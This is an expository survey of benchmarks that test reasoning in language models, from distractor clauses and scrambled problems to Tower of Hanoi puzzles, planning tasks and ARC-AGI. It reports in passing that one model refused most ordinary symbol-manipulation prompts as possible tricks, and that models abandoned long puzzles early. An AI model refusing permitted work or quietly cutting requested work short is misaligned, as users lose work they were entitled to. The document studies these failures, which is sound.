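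The filter is the weak point because a language model decided which clauses counted as irrelevant, and it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. A second model kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, and the two often disagreed, although the drop in accuracy was close to zero with either model as the judge. Neither study gave the questions to people, so they don't show how many human readers would subtract the small kiwis.

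Irrelevant sentences probably still mislead small models. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on word problems in Bangla, cites a test of seven models with 3 to 12 billion weights. When researchers inserted distracting sentences, standard models lost up to 41 points and reasoning models lost 14 to 20.

### Rewriting the logic and scrambling the text

In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (February 2026) changed the logical form of questions, which templates leave unchanged, while trying to keep the truth conditions the same. Their test has 1,108 questions about deductions from premises, family relations, number series and walking directions. They tested six main models: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B. Accuracy fell by an average of 28.8 per cent relative to the plain versions. When the prompt contained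 no examples, GPT-5's accuracy on the deductions fell from 98 to 56 per cent.

Borah and colleagues also tested two people, who averaged up to 99 per cent on both the plain and the rewritten questions, so the models seem to lose far more than a competent reader would. Two people is a very small sample, though, and many of the rewrites do more than reword the question. "5 km north and then 3 km east" becomes a walk of six legs, with detours that cancel out. Some number series replace each number with a 32-character code that a standard program computes from it. A model can recover the number only if it remembers the code, so these questions reward the memorisation that the test is meant to rule out.

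Some rewrites also change the meaning. In the family puzzles, "A is the brother of B" becomes a statement that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. But B's sister-in-law could be the sister of B's wife, and that sister's husband need not be B's brother. The deduction questions have a milder fault. "Humans are mammals" becomes a denial that if some entity is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Denying an if-then statement means asserting its first half and denying its second, so the new sentence also asserts that something is not an animal. That addition is harmless, but most readers would need a while to work out what the sentence means.

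The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Borah and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work step by step, its score on the rewritten deductions rose only from 56 to 61 per cent, but its score on the plain ones fell from 98 to 82, which halved the gap. The weakness is real, but there is no good way to tell how much of it is a weakness in reasoning. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

A cleaner design scrambles the text and tells the model exactly how to unscramble it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) applied 13 such transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They included reversing the word order, writing the problem in a zigzag across several lines, interleaving it with a second problem, and inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. None of them changes the mathematics,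 and a short program can reverse each one.

GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. The open models did much worse, with Nemotron-7B losing 53 per cent and Qwen3-30B losing 47, and some models solved nothing when the letters of two problems alternated. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Counting refusals as errors would make it look like one of the worst reasoners in the group.

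Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, which is plausible but not measured. Decoding is harder for a language model than it looks, because scrambling breaks its usual tokens into fragments that are rare in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent on the 2024 competition when the text of each problem snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 per cent when the same text snaked up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the model must have had trouble reading the grid, or used so much effort reading it that less room was left for the solution. This is a failure of consistency as defined earlier, but it doesn't show that the model solves competition problems by their resemblance to ones it has seen. The near-perfect scores of the strongest models are more informative, because text in this form is unlikely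 to match anything in their training data.

### Removing the right answer

A simpler edit to a multiple-choice question is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct option. If a question asks which planet is nearest the Sun, for example, the edit removes Mercury and leaves wrong options such as Venus and Mars. Somebody who knows the answer can still reject those, but a model that has only learned to associate the question with "Mercury" no longer has that option to choose. *None of the Others* (2025) adds that "none of the others" is a common option in real exams but seldom the right one, so a model that relies on association might do even worse than random guessing.

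In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 proprietary and open models. Accuracy fell by 10 to 93 per cent, and several large, widely used models fell below chance. Models trained explicitly for reasoning lost much less accuracy, but a model's size did not reliably predict how much it lost. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference.

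They also compared MMLU, a public set of exam questions, with a private set that models are unlikely to have seen. Before the edit, models did slightly better on the private questions, which would be surprising if contamination explained most of their success. The edit lowered their scores more on the public questions, so there was probably some contamination.

The scores below chance are harder to interpret. Random guessing would score at chance, so a lower score means something is pulling the model towards wrong options. The model may be choosing whichever remaining option sounds closest, which would support the pattern-completion account. Or it may have learned to avoid choosing "none", even though it might be able to rule out the other options. Human test-takers may also avoid "none", but Sánchez Salido and colleagues compare the models only with chance and with one another.

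### Answers that have to agree

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still contradict that answer when asked a related question. The best-known case is the failure, mentioned earlier, to learn "B is A" from "A is B", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They trained GPT-3 and Llama models further on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts about celebrities. It correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of reverse questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

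However, models can reverse the statement "A is B" when it is in the prompt. So they seem able to make the inference but lack access to a fact that training stored in only one direction. People have a similar limitation, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards. The reversal curse is good evidence that recall in language models follows the order of the training text. It is weaker evidence about how they reason from premises in the prompt, though a model may fail when it can't recall a stored fact it needs as a premise.

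Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Forecasts suit this test because their probabilities must fit together even before anyone knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for a ticket on the Republicans. A bettor who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that such a bettor could guarantee.

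Their program generated sets of logically related questions, asked language models to answer them and computed this measure from the answers. Models whose answers fitted together better also tended to make forecasts that proved more accurate, so the measure is useful when nobody can check the answers. It cannot replace checking them, since a model that put 50 per cent on every event and 50 per cent on its opposite would pass this test without knowing anything.

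### Sixteen right answers in a row

A test that asks each question only once cannot show whether a model always fails a question or fails it only now and then. In November 2026 a team at Google published a benchmark that repeats and rewords its questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions are easy for people, and a leading model's failure on them would look absurd. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

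The team kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. For each seed they wrote variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. This produced 315 families of one seed and four variants. Four people then answered each seed without tools, and the team kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of them got right. An audit for ambiguous wording, doubtful answers and variants that changed the task left 136 families. Finally, the team dropped one variant from each family, leaving four prompts per family and 544 in total, of which 316 include an image.

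Eighteen models each answered every prompt six times, without tools such as search or code. Kelly and colleagues report accuracy on one try and the chance that four answers in a row are all correct. They estimate the second figure by drawing four of the six answers without replacement. If a model gets five of the six right, its accuracy on one try is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Of the 15 ways to choose four answers from six, 5 leave out the wrong answer, so the estimate for four in a row is 5/15, or 33 per cent. If the same happens on all four prompts in a family, the estimate for getting all sixteen answers right is 1/3 to the fourth power, which is 1/81, or about 1 per cent.

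(Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48 per cent instead of 33. Averaged over many prompts, though, that method makes a model look more consistent than it is.)

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts right on one try. On the sixteen-answer measure they averaged 85.8 per cent.

| Model | One try | All sixteen right | All sixteen, mathematical and algorithmic families | All sixteen, visual families |
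|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

A gap between the first two columns does not necessarily mean that a model's answers change from one try to the next. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a success rate of 97.8 per cent would give it sixteen right answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because it gets roughly the same eleven prompts wrong on nearly every try and almost never fails the others. Its strict score therefore depends mostly on how many families contain a prompt it cannot do. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from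 prompts that a model fails all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes gets right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying capability, because in nearly every family of four prompts a model gets at least one right. This standard is lenient, but it seems fair for prompts that a model solves in only some runs. When a model fails one variant in all six runs and solves the other three every time, its failure depends on something in that variant. Either a narrow shortcut or a harder picture could explain it. Different models also often fail the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

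On the 136 seeds that survived the filters, people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, and a reviewer attributed all of the misses to human error rather than faults in the prompts. This figure is high partly because the filter had already removed every seed that more than one of the four people got wrong. Even so, it is below the one-try accuracy of the best models. Somebody with an independent 90.8 per cent chance on every question would get sixteen right in a row only about one time in five. The real rate would be higher, because people's errors cluster on the harder questions, but nobody measured it, since each person answered a seed once and never saw the variants. The benchmark therefore shows that leading models fall short of perfect consistency, but not that they are less consistent than people.

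Most of the wrong answers may come from misreading images rather than from faulty reasoning. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73 per cent to visual perception, chiefly misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and attributed 72 per cent to perception. Both judges are among the models being tested, and following a path through a picture could count as reasoning as well as perception. However, the effect of written steps supports the judges' labels. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote about 14 tokens before answering at its lowest effort setting and about 204 at its highest. Its sixteen-answer score rose from 57.2 to 98.3 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 83.7 to 90.2 per cent on visual families. Writing more steps helps when a model has to carry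 out a procedure, as the limits on a single pass would suggest, but helps much less when it has misread the picture.

People and models also do poorly on different kinds of questions. In the original set of 315 seeds, people did worst on mathematical and verbal questions and best on visual ones, and the reverse was true of the models. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right.

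About 8 per cent of the wrong answers closely fit the pattern-completion account. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. They make up less than 1 per cent of all the answers in the experiment, and the team had chosen the questions to mislead models.

Each seed and variant was selected because some model had failed it, so the prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions, and people who ask ordinary ones should see fewer failures than the table suggests. The selection also affects comparisons between generations. Prompts were chosen using the failures of seven older models, none of which is among the 18 in the main results, although answers from evaluated models also informed the audit and the choice of which variant to drop. GPT-5.5, one of the seven, scored 84.5 per cent on one try. Part of the gap between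 that and GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 is real progress, and part comes from choosing questions that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries got wrong.

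## Tests that make the same problem longer

The web has many short worked examples but very few long ones, so making a problem longer tests a system in a way that rewording it does not. A system that only adapts examples it has seen should do well on short problems and fail at some greater length, while one that has the general procedure can keep applying it because every step follows the same rule.

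The best-known tests of this kind use the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the solver moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the nine on top of it. Moving nine disks works the same way, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Each move is easy to find. Every second move, starting with the first, takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, and the move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

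But even a solver that has the procedure can make mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long solution, as in the earlier thousand-step example. The table shows how often a model would finish each puzzle without a mistake if its errors were independent.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
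| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model in the middle column solves the eight-disk puzzle three times in four but almost never solves the twelve-disk one, even though it works the same way on both. If it checks its work and corrects nine slips in ten, it moves one column to the right, which is a large improvement.

### Apple's four puzzles

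In June 2025, some of the Apple researchers who had recently studied altered word problems published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* of each. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

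The main comparison was between two models that write a long chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, and their counterparts that don't. The tests also included two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move, so one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

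The standard models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models were ahead on medium ones. Both fell to nearly zero accuracy on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, while R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 per cent of attempts and failed at nine. The models began to fail much sooner in River Crossing, at three pairs of people, although the solution takes only 11 crossings. The reasoning models also began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were well short of their token limit.

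Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems. They suggested that River Crossing was harder than a Tower of Hanoi with many times more moves because large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so few would have appeared in training. That fits the pattern-completion account, although nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as support for his long-standing criticism that these models do not reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data.

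### Objections to the puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) drew more attention than any other reply. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest error the paper points out is in Apple's River Crossing test, where models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version, but argued that their finding still holds because the models already failed with three pairs.

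That argument didn't hold up well with a stronger model. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases. It had little trouble with the boat for two, which Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is over. Nobody leaves their agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences work and the solver has to search for one. So the length of a solution is a poor guide to difficulty, though the model could keep up a simple pattern for 197 crossings.

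Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token budget has room for twelve disks but not thirteen, and Apple's revised version drops the puzzles above twelve. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens, which Lawsen concedes is well short of the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles of up to eight disks with a 30,000-token budget, found that no answer reached the limit, and concluded that the limit was not the main constraint.

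The models may have stopped when they could have continued. Lawsen quotes an answer in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The programmer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, saw the same in his own trials, where the models decided early that hundreds of steps were too many and looked for a shortcut. He therefore thinks the eight-disk puzzle tests whether a model can work through an algorithm, while the ten-disk puzzle tests whether it can find a shortcut.

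Early stopping would explain why the models wrote less on large puzzles, but it can't fully explain their failures. In Apple's simulator, eight-disk answers usually first went wrong around move 40 or 50 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, but it still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Errors could still accumulate in their test, though, since one bad move in any request ruins the whole solution.

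Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. This shows that the models had the procedure in some form. It is weak evidence of first-principles reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could well have memorised. It also doesn't show whether the models could carry out the procedure themselves, which was Apple's question.

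### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues tested that more directly by adding an algorithm to the prompt. They reasoned that the models should then solve larger puzzles, because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one. But in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the supplied text was the standard recursive procedure, which the models could probably already write from memory, so it may have given them no new information. After a critic raised this objection, Shojaee and colleagues added the test on Checker Jumping, which models should know less well. But the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. The model still has to search for the right moves, so it is unsurprising that the text didn't help.

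The experiment is still informative about the Tower of Hanoi. Models given the correct procedure went wrong after a few dozen moves, so the trouble was in carrying out the steps. The result does not show whether they made occasional slips or abandoned the procedure.

### Slips or a change of method

A constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 2 per cent of its moves wrong, its first mistake would come at around move 50 on average, which is about where Apple found it with eight disks. But at that rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, and it almost always completed them.

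Random sampling is not the cause either. Language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so a long answer is more likely to include an improbable one. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies build up. Attention has to pick the right tokens out of a long run of very similar ones, and its weights are always slightly off. The errors push in related directions, so their total grows in proportion to the length of the task. The answer stays correct until the total crosses a threshold, and then the model writes a wrong token. They turned this into a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, *r* for the noise and *q* for the number of directions in which an error can push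 the answer. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* *c*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Since each extra disk roughly doubles the length, a model that solves some size of puzzle 98 per cent of the time would solve the next three sizes 63, 22 and 6 per cent of the time. That looks like a sudden collapse, but the model is doing the same thing throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. A good fit with two adjustable parameters can't prove the mechanism, and they report that a different assumption about how errors grow fits about as well. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

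Raju and Netrapalli present the formula as an alternative to Apple's conclusion and to an older one. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested models on tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. Long multiplication needs 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers, 16 for two four-digit numbers and 100 for two ten-digit numbers, plus the carrying. The paper suggested from such tests that transformers lack the power to chain simple operations. That explanation now looks weak, because the theorems on depth show that writing out steps removes the limit in principle. Raju and Netrapalli also tested chaining directly. They gave models a starting number and a list of instructions to repeatedly multiply it by one small number and add another. Accuracy fell as the chain grew, following the curve that the formula predicts.

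In Apple's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This is hard to explain by accumulation alone. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model went wrong on moves it had got right in the smaller puzzle. It should also have written a similar amount of text by move 50, unless its chains of thought were very different. The most likely explanation is that the larger number in the question led the model to take a different approach.

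*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Linzen's laboratory, provides more direct evidence of such a switch. Each question gives the model a string of symbols and an invented grammar, which is a list of rules such as "S can become X followed by Y". The model has to decide whether the rules can produce the string. Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars of up to 500 rules, with strings of up to 50 symbols, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them before. Guessing scores 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4, o4-mini 59.2 and GPT-4.1 53.9, and all the models dropped to about chance on the largest grammars.

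With the standard method, doubling the length of the string takes about eight times as much work. The models' output grew much more slowly, peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then shrank. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the GPT-4.1 models' written steps into those that worked through the rules and those that relied on loose cues, such as the length of the string. Relying on cues became the main approach at about the point where the output stopped growing. The chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini are hidden, so their switch is inferred from how much they wrote. A language model did the sorting, and the tests date from spring 2025, but a change of method explains these results better than accumulated errors do.

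### Newer models and longer plans

Most of the puzzle results come from models that companies have since replaced. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, published April 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. It reports that accuracy fell rapidly once each puzzle passed a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent, and that longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

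Researchers who run these tests treat an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of a real algorithm. But their formula for accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks, the accuracy per move raised to the power 2^*n* − 1, gives an abrupt fall even for a solver that never changes its method.

Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem is more recent than any of these tests. He gave no supporting results in Quanta Magazine, and said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's tests. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so the claim is plausible but has not been publicly tested. Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further, if unevenly. He calls the limit an "inference horizon", set by how many steps training has taught a model to follow. He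 thinks that in most cases the model still has not learned the algorithm.

The evidence is better on planning, where a model must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. PlanBench, from Kambhampati's group, was for years a standard example of a test that language models failed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97 per cent on four of its problem sets, including one that disguises the block-stacking puzzle. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, with large differences between sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with outside planning software.

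PlanBench is a limited test of length, because its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program such as Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition.

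| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

(Some of these counts also appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, under the name PlanBench. They belong to this harder set.)

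Several of the models' plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Because the tasks were new, no model could have copied such a plan whole from its training data. A model could have recognised the type of problem, and in four domains Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the original puzzle behind the random names in its chain of thought. In the four domains it never identified, it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with ordinary names. This is good evidence that it used a procedure that does not depend on the wording. The procedure was not reliable, since the model still failed about a third of the tasks. The conventional planner needed only a single processor core.

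### What a long failure shows

A person who had to recite 1,023 moves with no disks or paper would almost certainly make a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. None of these studies measured how far people get, so this comparison rests on common sense. It also slightly favors the models, because a chain of thought serves as paper. A patient person with a pencil could probably complete the 255 moves for eight disks by redrawing the pegs after each move, but the models of early 2025 mostly could not.

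The models therefore failed by Linzen's standard of applying an algorithm reliably. Their failure is much weaker evidence that they lacked the algorithm, since they could write it as a program. It also does not show that they cannot reason about shorter problems.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system handles each move in separate calls to a language model, which vote until one answer is ahead by a set number of votes. The software throws out replies that show signs of confusion.

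Voting works so well because it shrinks small error rates very quickly. Suppose each call is right 99 per cent of the time, the calls err independently, and an answer wins once it leads by four votes. Even if all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, that move wins only about once in 96 million steps. A model on its own would need similar accuracy to finish the puzzle in one go. Because the software breaks the task into single moves and corrects the errors, the result shows that models can make individual moves very well. It doesn't show that one model can keep track of a million of them.

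## Tests with unfamiliar rules

The Tower of Hanoi has the same rules everywhere, and its solution is in countless textbooks, so a model that solves it may be repeating a procedure from its training data. To find out whether a system can cope with rules it has never met, testers have to invent new ones. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.)

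Chollet explained the thinking behind the ARC tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games is very skilled, but it may be useless at a game invented yesterday. A child who plays the new game passably after five minutes has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly competition. Its paper on the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

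These puzzles don't quite test first-principles reasoning as defined earlier, because the solver has to infer the rule from examples before applying it. The solver can go wrong at either step.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original set, consists of a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. In one easy puzzle of this type, each first grid contains several coloured shapes, and the second is the same picture without the highest and lowest shapes.

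The puzzles should require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that the world consists of objects, so reading the whole web should give a solver little advantage. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that their scores rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, but it was scored on private ones. The higher score passed the 85 per cent target of the foundation's competition, so the test had in effect been beaten after five years. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes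 the jump to models that write a chain of thought, and reports that models without one still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. A month after the competition closed, the company Poetiq had a verified score of 54 per cent at $30.57 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Competition entries passed 85 per cent in December 2026, 21 months after the test's release.

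The foundation suspects that part of this progress comes from training. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful chains of thought. After millions of puzzles, few private ones would differ much from those the model had trained on, and it would have little to learn on the spot. *ARC-AGI-3* offers one piece of evidence. The models receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours, but the model's chain of thought called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Its training data must therefore have included ARC puzzles. This is unsurprising because many of them are public, and it doesn't show how much of the score depends on them.

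### Right answers by unintended rules

o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 were well above the 64 per cent that people had averaged on a somewhat easier set of the puzzles. But a solver can get the right grid by a rule that the designer never had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked into this. Most of the team, including Melanie Mitchell, work at the Santa Fe Institute.

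One study tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 deliberately easy test items in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each model had to state its rule in words along with its answer. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through some other pattern, and those that didn't fit the examples. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

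In one puzzle the rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number and return the second smallest. For a row coded 2, 5, 7, both rules give 5, but for 7, 2, 5 the right answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The two rules happened to give the same answer on the test grid, so Claude's answer counted as correct. In the puzzle with the highest and lowest shapes, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

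| Solver | Correct, grids as numbers | Correct, grids as images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% |

(The models could run Python code in these tests. The last column refers to grids as numbers for the models and as images for people.)

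The gap between models and people in the last column is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those were shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human share would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no code numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they read the grids as numbers.

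A model may also state a rule other than the one it used. The researchers checked a sample and found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90 per cent of cases, including cases where the answer was wrong. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, though a model could still have found the answer first and described it with a rule afterwards.

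When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them but solved only 29.2 per cent, because it often misread the size of the grid or failed to draw the answer correctly. A score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so a solver can pick an unintended rule that fits them all without making a logical mistake. But people tend to pick the rule that carries over to new cases, and a system that picks a different one will fail later without warning.

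In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply a rule to new grids. They wrote a generator that produced 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open reasoning models they tested, solved 63.5 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

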